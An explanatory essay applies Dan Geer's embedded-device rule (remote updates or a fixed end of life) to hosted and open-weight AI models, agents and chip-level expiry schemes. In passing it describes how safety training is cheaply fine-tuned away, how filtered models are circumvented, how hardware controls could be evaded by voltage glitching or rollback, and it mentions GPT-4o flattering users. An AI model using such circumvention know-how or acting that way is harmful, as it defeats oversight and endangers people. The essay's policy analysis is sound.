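# Dan Geer's rule on remote updates and end of life, applied to deployed AI systems

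## What Geer proposed for embedded devices

Dan Geer's rule on remote updates is a computer security proposal for embedded devices, which are computers inside other products, such as home routers, cameras or pumps. It addresses devices that stay in use long after their makers have lost interest in them. Under the rule, such a device must either have a channel through which its maker or owner can update it remotely, or be certain to stop working by a fixed date. A device with such a channel must also be able to refuse a command. Geer wrote the rule for hardware, but a similar choice arises for AI models that anyone may download, because a developer can neither update such a model nor take it back after releasing it.

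Geer is a security analyst. According to OWASP's *Dan Geer*, his career includes work on the network login system Kerberos and a 2003 paper on how monopoly in software harms security. He presented the rule at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2014. He was then security chief of In-Q-Tel, which the trade magazine CIO described as the US intelligence community's venture funding operation, but he spoke only for himself.

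### The argument in the keynote

The rule comes from the proposal on fallbacks and resiliency, one of ten policy proposals in Geer's keynote *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014). He began with systems that must not fail but at some point will. One remedy is to install a spare in advance. Cryptographers, for instance, want to be able to switch to another encryption method when the current one becomes unsafe. That works only if designers have built the second method into both ends of the connection from the start, along with a way for either end to force the change. Geer concluded that a general duty to install spares might be a bad idea. The alternative is to upgrade the machines remotely when the need arises. Most of these machines are embedded, so he asked whether embedded systems should be required to have a remote management interface, the channel through which a maker or owner can update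 or command a device from a distance.

If an embedded device has no remote update mechanism, the only way to fix a flaw discovered late is to visit every unit. Geer thought this would probably be infeasible because the maker will be unable to find some units, others will be in places nobody can return to, and there will be too many to visit in any case.

If an embedded device has a remote management interface, a skilled attacker will concentrate on it. After breaking in, the attacker can use the owner's management functions to keep control for a long time and stay hidden.

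Geer accepted embedded devices both with and without remote interfaces, but set a requirement for each. He wanted them to be "more like humans", by which he did not mean artificially intelligent. He said a device without a remote interface must be "certain to die no later than some fixed time", and a device with one must be "sufficiently self-protecting that it is capable of refusing a command". He called these properties inevitable death and purposive resistance, and thought engineers should copy both from the human condition.

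The fixed date limits how long an attacker can exploit a flaw that no one can repair. It has to be part of the design so that it takes effect without anyone having to find the device. The limit matters because attackers can sometimes reach a device that its maker cannot. Geer had addressed this apparent contradiction a few months earlier in *APT in a World of Rising Interdependence* (2014), a speech at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Any device that accepts input from a network can misbehave when the input is malicious and well chosen, so outsiders may commandeer a machine that its maker cannot repair.

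The duty to refuse is harder to define, and Geer did not say how a device should decide which commands to refuse. Checking the sender's credentials would stop an ordinary intruder, but not one who had stolen those credentials or taken over the maker's update service. In the NSA speech, Geer named hostile takeover of the update mechanism as the paramount risk of all automatic updating. To stop such an attacker, a device would need some basis for refusing a command that looks entirely genuine.

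Short accounts of the rule tend to leave this duty out. Slashdot's *Do Embedded Systems Need a Time To Die?*, from May 2014, reported only that devices without secure remote management should have an end of life. CIO, covering a talk Geer gave that year at the Security of Things Forum in Cambridge, Massachusetts, included both duties. Geer's own summary in the keynote, "a trio of baby steps", also left out refusal. The steps were that a device without a remote interface must not live for ever, that a device meant to live for ever must have one, and that for data protection it is better to switch over to a spare than to swap a part out. The first two are logically equivalent. Without refusal, the rule reads as a simple endorsement of remote control, under which any device with an update channel may run for ever, but Geer was much more pessimistic about the channel than that.

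He was also modest about the whole proposal. In the keynote, he gave each topic a one-line verdict, such as "yes" for mandatory reporting of security failures and "no" for internet voting. His verdict on resiliency was "too complicated for one policy".

### Earlier versions

Geer had set out the dilemma and both duties in almost the same words six years before the keynote, in a post to the security mailing list Dailydave. In February 2008 a contributor to the list complained that printers, cameras and internet phones were an overlooked way into company networks. Geer (2008), in *Re: Printers*, replied that embedded systems already outnumbered keyboards and displays by two orders of magnitude and that future threats would lie there. Unlike the keynote, the post credits Agent Smith, a character in the *Matrix* films, with the line that the purpose of life is to end. It also gives only two reasons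 why visiting every device would fail, and Geer later added a third, that some units can no longer be found.

In November 2013 Geer presented the idea to the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that runs spy satellites. In a passage from that talk, *Trends in cyber security* (2013), quoted by the Linux news site LWN.net, he gave policymakers a choice between requiring embedded devices to destroy themselves at some age and making remote management a condition of deployment. He wanted to reverse the combination of "long lived and not reachable".

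In the government talks, Geer added an argument about the number of devices. He worried about monoculture, a large population of nearly identical machines, in which an attacker has to build only one piece of malware instead of millions. He told the NSA audience that a handful of silent, forgotten devices poses no risk to society, but that the quantities already in use do. He cited simulations by Sean Gorman in which the danger of cascading failure across a network rose sharply once 43% of it shared a single exploitable flaw. Geer had some sympathy for the people who build monocultures, since making machines alike is the only hope of managing them centrally. But central management brings back the risk of a hijacked update service, and one hijacking would be enough to compromise a whole population of identical machines.

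### The home router

Geer used the home router to show that his concern was practical. A router's software combines a snapshot of the Linux operating system from when the maker designed the product with drivers for the cheapest chips then available. Linux has since changed, and Geer asserted that the makers could no longer rebuild their own software from its source code. His colleague Jim Gettys measured the average age of the code on cheap routers at four to five years, which is long enough for the public catalogue of known flaws to list numerous ways to attack them remotely. Someone who took over enough routers could keep control of them without the households noticing, then put a large fraction of internet users offline. Recovery would mean throwing the routers away, and the replacements in the shops would probably have the same weaknesses.

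*Embedded Systems Security* (Gettys, 2014), a set of slides for a talk given three months after the keynote, explains how the code gets so old. A chip vendor freezes one version of Linux and writes closed drivers for it. The manufacturer ships the result, has no financial reason to revise it, and usually stops issuing updates about a year after sale. Users have to install any updates themselves.

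This exposes a gap in Geer's rule. A router may have an interface for updates and still receive none because nobody is writing them. Read literally, the rule lets such a device run indefinitely, although in practice it is no better off than one without an interface. Gettys based his test on maintenance instead. He wanted a secure supply of updates for as long as a device is in use, with the owner holding ultimate control. He doubted that companies could provide this, since devices easily outlive most organisations, and he thought only maintenance by a community might succeed in the long run. He left open whether devices that nobody maintains should shut themselves down.

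### How the rule stands for devices now

The security writer Bruce Schneier had made the same diagnosis some months before the keynote. *Security Risks of Embedded Systems* (Schneier, 2014) called embedded computers "riddled with vulnerabilities" with no good way to patch them, and compared their state to that of personal computers in the mid-1990s. Schneier returned to the problem in April 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) divided systems into the patchable and the unpatchable. Schneier and Raghavan expected the defence to win eventually for phones, web browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch. Flaws in household appliances and industrial equipment,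 however, are easy to find, even without powerful AI, and hard or impossible to repair.

For devices that can't be patched, they proposed containment instead of Geer's fixed end of life. They argued that a fridge, thermostat or industrial controller should sit behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall and should not connect freely to the internet. The advantage over a fixed date is that the owner keeps a working machine. But containment moves Geer's problem to the firewall, which in many homes is the router and which now has to be reachable, maintained and resistant to takeover.

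European and American lawmakers and regulators have taken up the problem of old devices, but neither set of rules requires a device to stop working.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year in which support will end and, where technically feasible, have the product notify them when that date arrives. After that, the owner may keep using the unsupported device indefinitely.

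The Act therefore closes much of the gap that the router exposed, because it requires the maker to keep producing updates and to provide a way to deliver them. It strongly favours the remote interface. Where the maker's risk assessment finds the requirement applicable, the maker must turn on automatic security updates by default and explain how the owner can postpone them or opt out. If the owner opts out, a long-lived device no longer receives repairs automatically, and the Act sets no end date for the device. The Act partly matches Geer's duty to refuse by requiring devices to block unauthorised access and to protect commands and programs against changes that the user has not authorised. These requirements concern permission, and they do not clearly cover a hostile command sent with the maker's own credentials.

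The main obligations do not apply until 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to give warning of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning of them. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that date for the reporting duties.

In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires civilian agencies of the federal executive branch to remove unsupported devices from the boundary of their networks. These include routers, firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from outside. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects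 or issues fixes. TechSpot reported that agencies must list their equipment within three months, replace unsupported devices within twelve and remove all of them within eighteen. SANS, a security training organisation, also mentions requirements at 24 months as part of a continuing process for managing such devices. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the directive extends to agencies' contracts for managed network hardware and for services that others host on their behalf. CISA strongly encourages everyone else to do the same but does not require it.

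Under this approach, the owner has to find the old device and disconnect it. Geer expected this to fail for embedded systems in general because nobody can find some of the units. It is more likely to work inside a government, where agencies can be ordered to take an inventory first, but no such order applies to the same model of router in a private home.

### Terms for AI models

A remote update to an AI model has to reach the file that holds its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and people use it over a network, so the provider can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, copy, alter and run. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour and costs far less than the original training.

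## The case that released AI models break the rule

Geer wanted policymakers to rule out devices that are both long-lived and unreachable. An open-weight model has both properties. The file does not wear out, the copies have no expiry date, and the developer cannot reach them. On this view, a company that publishes the weights of a capable model does what Geer wanted to stop makers of routers and cameras from doing.

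AI researchers and policymakers do not appear to have cited the 2014 rule by name, so applying it to AI is an analogy. But several of them have described the same problem for their own reasons, and Geer himself came close to describing it.

### Uncorrectable and unlocatable

In *A Rubicon* (2018), an essay for the Hoover Institution, Geer argued that people should never trust an algorithm produced by machine learning unless they can usefully examine why it made a decision. He said they must secure that ability before they come to depend on the algorithm, because going back afterwards will be difficult, if it is possible at all. He saw autonomy as the underlying issue, and said that any one of three properties is enough to produce it: "uninterrogatable, uncorrectable, unlocatable". He expected these properties to reinforce each other when combined.

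"Uncorrectable" and "unlocatable" describe the device that worried Geer in 2014, which its maker can neither repair remotely nor find to repair by hand. In the essay, though, his remedy was to keep non-digital ways of doing things working, so that society could manage without the algorithms. He did not restate the rule there or ask for an update channel or a fixed end of life.

From the developer's position, downloaded weights fit both words, and arguably the third as well. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study of how openness affects the security of large language models, points out that a model's weights have no clear link to its behaviour, even when the developer has published everything. But the fit is imperfect in two ways. Geer was mainly concerned with algorithms that modify themselves, which a file of weights does not do. And whoever holds a copy of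 the weights can correct that copy, although no one can correct all of them.

### Three ways to deploy a model

Whether a model breaks the rule depends on how its developer deploys it. A hosted model has the remote update channel that Geer asked for, a model inside a product has one as long as somebody maintains it, and downloaded weights have none.

| | Hosted model | Model inside a product | Downloaded open weights |
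|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update it | The provider, for all users at once | The product's maker, while it supports the product | Whoever holds the copy |
| Who can end it | The provider | The maker, if the design allows it, or the owner | Each holder, for that copy only |
| What happens to copies | They stay with the provider unless someone steals them | Each unit has one, within reach while the channel works | They spread without limit, often in altered form |

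The provider of a hosted model can do more than update it. It can also monitor the model, set rate limits, revoke a user's access, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, as Toh and Jain (2026) describe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The developer loses all these powers over any copy that somebody downloads. A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if someone steals its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

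*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Geer asked for this kind of safety net in *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, an interview with The Cipher Brief from around the end of 2024. He said that anyone who uses automatic updates needs automatic rollback "at the very least".

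OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If OpenAI found a fault in the model, it could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

The comparison is about what OpenAI could do, and is not evidence that the open model caused more harm. Casper and colleagues do not report a fault in gpt-oss-120b that made OpenAI want to withdraw it. The number of downloads is also not the number of users, since one person may download the model repeatedly and another may pass copies to many others.

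A model inside a product falls between the two. According to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026), developers retrain and replace models within weeks, while the machines that contain them change over years. The makers of earlier connected devices planned poorly for this mismatch. Updates failed, security certificates expired and companies abandoned devices in the field. An abandoned AI product, like the unmaintained router, has an update channel that nobody uses. A product built on an open-weight model also inherits that model's flaws, as Bengio and colleagues note. The model's developer cannot reach the product to fix them, so the repair depends on the product's maker.

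Once a model's weights are public, nobody can roll back all existing copies, according to Bengio and colleagues. The nearest thing to a recall is for hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the model down, which makes copies harder to find and significantly hinders many casual malicious users. More determined people can still get the model if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

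Taking down a released model helps less than removing most old routers would. Geer worried about large numbers of identical machines, not a few forgotten ones, but a person who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one copy. The people who still have a copy after a takedown probably include those most determined to misuse it.

Licences do not make up for the lack of remote updates or an end of life either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. It describes open weights as having "no undo button".

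The copies also change as they spread. Users fine-tune them, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, build them into agents and upload the results, which others then alter again. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to these descendants. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training without the user noticing. A recall would therefore have to cover a growing number of modified models, many of which the developer has never seen.

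How much this matters depends on what the models can do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but such a restriction achieves much less if freely available models can do similar work.

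### Who a patch protects

If developers could remotely update every copy of an open-weight model, the model would seem to satisfy Geer's rule. But the updates would achieve less than they do for a router, for two reasons.

First, developers do not know how to repair a model reliably. Most software patches change a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updaters deliver them. For a language model, the cheap methods are fine-tuning and unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Zingg and colleagues report that these methods often fail to remove a flaw and sometimes only hide it better. To be certain the flaw is gone, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do after every discovery. Even a retrained model could produce unsafe answers, because it generates new text that nobody has checked in advance. *From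 Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also notes that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, although it adds that conventional software has some long-lived unpatchable flaws too.

A hosted model's weights are just as hard to repair, but its provider can instead filter the model's answers, block a user or bring back an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off.

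The second reason, according to Zingg and colleagues, is that patches do not protect people from jailbreaks the way they protect them from ordinary security flaws. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. The victim of an ordinary security flaw is usually the person running the software. That person has an interest in installing the patch, and each installation leaves attackers with fewer targets. But if someone uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon, the victims are other people, who may never have used the model. The person misusing it has no reason to install a patch that would end the misuse. Honest users who install the patch do not make the public safer, because the attacker does not use their copies.

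Other flaws are much more like ordinary software flaws. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor whose product page contains hidden text that makes shopping agents buy a more expensive item. Here the victim is the person running the model, who would want the repair. An update channel for open weights would therefore help honest users, even though it would not stop misuse. It would be awkward to build, because people can run the weights offline, where update notices can't reach them, and a patch for the original model may not work on a fine-tuned copy.

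Router owners also have a weak interest in patching, because in Geer's example the people who lose their internet connection are mostly not the owners of the hijacked routers, and the owners may notice nothing. But they are not trying to prevent patching, and a maker can solve the problem by turning on automatic updates. Geer's rule deals with absent or indifferent owners, while the owner who matters most with open weights is hostile and has full control of the machine. An expiry date would have to work against that same owner.

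An unmaintained router becomes easier to attack over time as more of its flaws become known. The extra danger from releasing a model may instead shrink as newer models overtake it, unless people find better ways to fine-tune the released model or connect it to more powerful tools.

### Safeguards built in before release

Defenders of open release can reply that a model needs no later correction if its developer leaves the dangerous part out. Zingg and colleagues agree that developers must secure a model before release, assuming that an adversary will tamper with it. OpenAI took a step in this direction with its gpt-oss models. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that even versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability.

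The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This resembles Geer's duty to refuse a command, but an owner who wants to remove it can. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it. Some researchers have therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material.

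The most detailed public test appears in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

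The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Over 90% of documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then select which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

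The team measured the result with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the filtered models' protection, although it quickly undid one of the leading added safeguards. This matters because honest users often fine-tune models for ordinary purposes and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

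O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run their attack, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think the harder part for an attacker may be finding good training material, since the documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. But they did not test how much material an attacker would need for real weapons work. Their models were also small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of similar size.

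A more basic weakness is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the team gave filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An attacker with the right documents can therefore get around the filter, though having those documents already makes the model less necessary.

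Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Casper and colleagues mention a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They also leave open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in hacking and cyber defence. This gap is serious because hacking is the ability that prompted the debate over Mythos.

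Later work suggests that developers can make tampering harder still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also interrupted normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, which in their tests was medical. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the data had only been filtered. The method reduced performance on other material, but the trade-off improved as models grew.

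These results may not hold for the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering more effective in larger models, but they tested only models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Developers of specialised biology models have already adopted filtering. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in models of that type.

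Even a very good filter covers only the dangers that a developer has foreseen. Geer's rule exists because people discover some flaws late, and in The Cipher Brief interview he doubted that anyone could test an AI system properly without putting it into live use. GPT-4o's fault emerged in live use. Staged release partly addresses this problem by giving a growing group of users limited access before the developer publishes the weights. During that period the developer can still correct or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public.

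## How an AI system could be given an expiry date

Geer's rule offers two remedies for flaws found after release, updates and a fixed end of life. Several researchers have proposed something similar to the second for AI, and their proposals differ mainly in where they place the time limit.

### What a fixed lifetime buys

An invented example shows how much a fixed lifetime can help. Suppose a maker ships N units of a device each month, each unit works for exactly L months, and the maker stops shipping when someone finds a flaw that it cannot repair. If the maker has been shipping for at least L months, N × L units are in use at that point. Some are new and others are about to expire, so on average they have L/2 months left. The remaining exposure, counted in months of use by flawed units, is about:

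N × L × L/2 = N × L² / 2

With N = 1,000, this comes to 288,000 unit-months for a 24-month life and 18,000 for a 6-month life. Cutting the lifetime to a quarter cuts the exposure to a sixteenth, partly because fewer units are in use, 6,000 instead of 24,000. If customers replaced every expired unit to keep 24,000 running, the maker would have to ship 4,000 a month, and the exposure would be 72,000 unit-months, a quarter of the figure for the 24-month life.

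The calculation assumes that every unit expires on its date. An expiry date for routers is useful if it works on most of them, because an owner who disables the clock in one router has only one working router. But someone who removes the clock from one copy of an AI model can easily duplicate that copy. If 1,000 people run the altered copy, they add 1,000 unit-months every month. They pass the 18,000 unit-months of the 6-month example after a year and a half, and nothing stops them from continuing. A model's expiry date therefore has to withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove it.

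### Agents that stop after a set number of steps

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, such as ordering goods or changing files. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, discussed agents that keep running after their owners stop paying attention to them. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away, and others might struggle to find where the agent was running. Geer had a similar worry about forgotten devices.

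Zittrain's remedy is to have an agent halt after a set number of steps until a person restarts it. The idea comes from the internet's "time to live", a limit on how many times routers may pass on a packet of data. A badly configured network can send a packet round in circles, but once the packet reaches its limit, the next router discards it. Some kinds of agent could have a higher limit than others. Each agent would carry its limit on a label, so that anyone who came across one with a limit of a million steps could wonder what it was for.

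The limit on packets works because the routers that enforce it do not belong to the sender. If an agent's limit sits in its owner's software, the owner can remove it. Zittrain also wanted agents to identify themselves as agents, and suggested capping legal liability as a reward. Shops and websites could then be wary of unlabeled agents, and in principle they could enforce step limits too.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, already puts a simple time limit on recurring tasks. Users can schedule a prompt to repeat during a session, for example to check on a long-running job. Seven days after its creation, the task runs one last time and deletes itself. This limits how long a forgotten task can continue, but it does not stop a user who wants the agent to keep going, because they can recreate the task or choose another kind of schedule that lasts longer.

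*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes time limits for an agent's permissions instead of for the agent itself. Each permission specifies a resource, an operation, the conditions for using it and a lifetime. An agent that delegates work to another agent can pass on a permission with the same or a shorter lifetime, but not a longer one. Otherwise, agents could extend a permission indefinitely by passing it on. The system deletes expired permissions, so an attacker who takes over an agent cannot use them.

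Time is only a rough guide to whether an agent still needs a permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission can outlast its task or run out before the task is done. Shorter lifetimes make it more likely that a permission runs out mid-task, and people who receive too many renewal requests tire of them and grant broad, standing approval. The paper recommends additional limits, such as a maximum number of uses and events that cancel a permission early.

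### Expiry for models and weights

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "mortal AI", a program that cannot run on compliant hardware after a built-in date. The hardware would contain its own clock and run only software that comes with a mathematical proof that it follows agreed rules. Such a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, and the paper cites a proof checker only 300 lines long. The paper also describes chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. If the tokens expired quickly, their issuer could shut down every dependent system by ending the supply. The paper compares this to dangerous bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, which die if they escape from the laboratory.

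Mortal AI takes up one sentence in a list of research challenges, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that some components of their wider scheme did not yet exist. They expected the powerful systems in this scheme to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to prove things about. AI would first turn what a network had learned into that code. Today's language models are neural networks, so the proposal would not put an expiry date on the kind of model that people download now.

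*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) describes a way to tie ordinary weights to a single machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can hold keys and run code that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The protected part produces signed evidence of its identity, which the developer's licensing server checks against the chip maker's certificates. The server then sends the key for decrypting the weights, locked so that only that machine's protected part can open it. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them without saving the decrypted version to disk. The encrypted file cannot be used on another machine, even if the licence is copied with it, because the licence contains the identity of the original hardware.

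Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers, and Vinjam has patent applications pending on several parts of their design. They want developers to distribute models that run on customers' machines without losing control of who may use them. Their licence prevents copying but has no expiry date. Adding one would require the protected part to delete the key on a set date unless the developer renewed it, and the machine to erase the decrypted weights from its memory.

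The weights are most exposed while the model is running. Some of the protected parts that Vinjam and Narukulla list are small security chips that can hold a key but cannot run a large model. The decrypted weights then have to be held elsewhere in the machine, where an owner with full control could try to copy them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that most trusted execution environments still depend on general-purpose processors. In one evaluation, graphics chips ran models about 12 times faster on average, but data can travel unencrypted between the two kinds of chip. Gomes considers this protection practical for smaller models now, but not yet for the largest.

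### Chips that need regular updates

The most developed proposal would build the expiry date into the AI hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes what goes in and out. The second processor would need an update to its firmware (its built-in, low-level software) at regular intervals, such as every three months. Without the update, it would block the AI chip from operating.

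*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which each update would specify its own lifetime and a clock inside the device would count it down. If the owner did not install a new update before that time ran out, the device would lock down. A later version might instead fall back to restrictive rules that still allowed small computations. The first updates might last only a month, so that fixes for early bugs would reach every device quickly, and later ones could last longer.

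This design combines the two options in Geer's rule. The device has an update channel and could run for a long time if someone maintained it, but it stops working if the updates stop. A router can run unrepaired for years after its maker loses interest, whereas a chip of this kind would stop within a few months of its last update, even if its owner had disconnected it to avoid new rules.

The design does not protect against a hijacked update service, since an attacker who could approve updates could also keep the devices running. It also adds a new risk, because every device locks down if the parties who must approve the next update cannot agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the life of the current version, but a member of that group could then secretly sign an extension and keep using the old version after everyone else had accepted stricter rules.

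They considered a gentler alternative, in which owners would prove which version they were running and face penalties if it was out of date. An owner could cheat by installing the update, proving it was installed and then going back to the old version. Even if the device prevented that, the owner could delay the update until everyone else had installed it. A deadline built into the device limits that delay.

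A chip's expiry date does not automatically apply to the models that run on it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could encrypt a model's weights before exporting them, so that only approved devices with the same protection could decrypt them. Every copy of the model would then depend on hardware that needs regular renewal, and an update could presumably withdraw permission to run a faulty model.

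Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes operating licences for machines that are rarely or never online, such as those in military systems, industrial plants and sensitive government sites. The hardware could check the licence by itself, and would slow down or shut off when it expired. The owner would renew the licence whenever the machine had a connection, or someone could deliver a new one by hand. A long licence suits a remote site, but it also lets the site keep running for longer after the issuer decides not to renew. Gomes offers these controls as an alternative to restricting open-weight models, because many countries cannot train their own.

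An expiry date that works offline needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down or set back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a counter that can only go up, with the device constantly correcting its rate for temperature and pressure. Such a clock would also prevent owners from saving up licences and using them all at once. The paper leaves open how to stop an owner from changing the counter's speed by heating or cooling the device or interfering with its power supply. Gomes describes a partial solution, a research system called Keyfort, which adds timekeeping and protection against reverting to older software to one type of trusted execution environment, with only about 750 extra lines of trusted code.

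### Plain weights and older chips

None of these mechanisms works on plain weights, which are an ordinary file without a clock. A developer could write an expiry date into the software that runs the model, but the owner could delete the date or use other software. Training the model to stop answering after a certain date would not help much either. The model would have to get the date from a machine that the owner controls, and the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals would probably remove this behaviour too. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. Anyone with a copy of such weights can run them on suitable hardware.

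An expiry date is therefore possible only if the developer never publishes the unencrypted weights and instead releases an encrypted model that runs only on approved hardware. Such a release would keep some benefits of open weights. As Vinjam and Narukulla point out, users' questions would stay on their own machines, and the model would keep working if the provider's service failed. But users could no longer freely examine, alter and share the weights, so it would not be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

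The encryption would also have to stay secure on every device. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker needs to compromise many chips to break rules on training new models, but that one may be enough to extract a powerful model, which would be the freed copy in the example above.

Existing hardware is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the new components to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Chips with the new components would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the older ones in that work. The older chips would stay useful for longer for running existing models, and Gomes notes that people can already run compressed models on consumer hardware.

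Gomes replies that rules can work without covering everything at once. Governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer over many years, by setting stricter standards for new production while the old products were still in use. If all new AI chips had the controls, the share of chips without them would shrink. This is a good answer where the harm depends on the total amount of computing, as in training very large models, but it is weaker for misuse that needs only one copy of a model and one old machine. Petrie and colleagues expect their system to govern only the most computing-intensive AI, since determined people will always find some chips outside it.

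Other methods would be faster but less secure. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers might be able to change the firmware on existing chips so that the chips need occasional authorisation to keep working. Chips usually accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept forged firmware by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature.

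### How far to trust the hardware

Some parts of the chip proposal already existed when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. One prototype monitored a chip's power use. Nvidia had released an early version of a trusted execution environment for its AI chips, but did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and Private Machines sold small security devices with the highest official rating for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken the current models, although someone had broken an older IBM one. Designers would still have to adapt this protection to the shape and heat of AI chips. The complete system was only a proposal, but Petrie and Aarne hoped it would be ready for large data centres by 2027.

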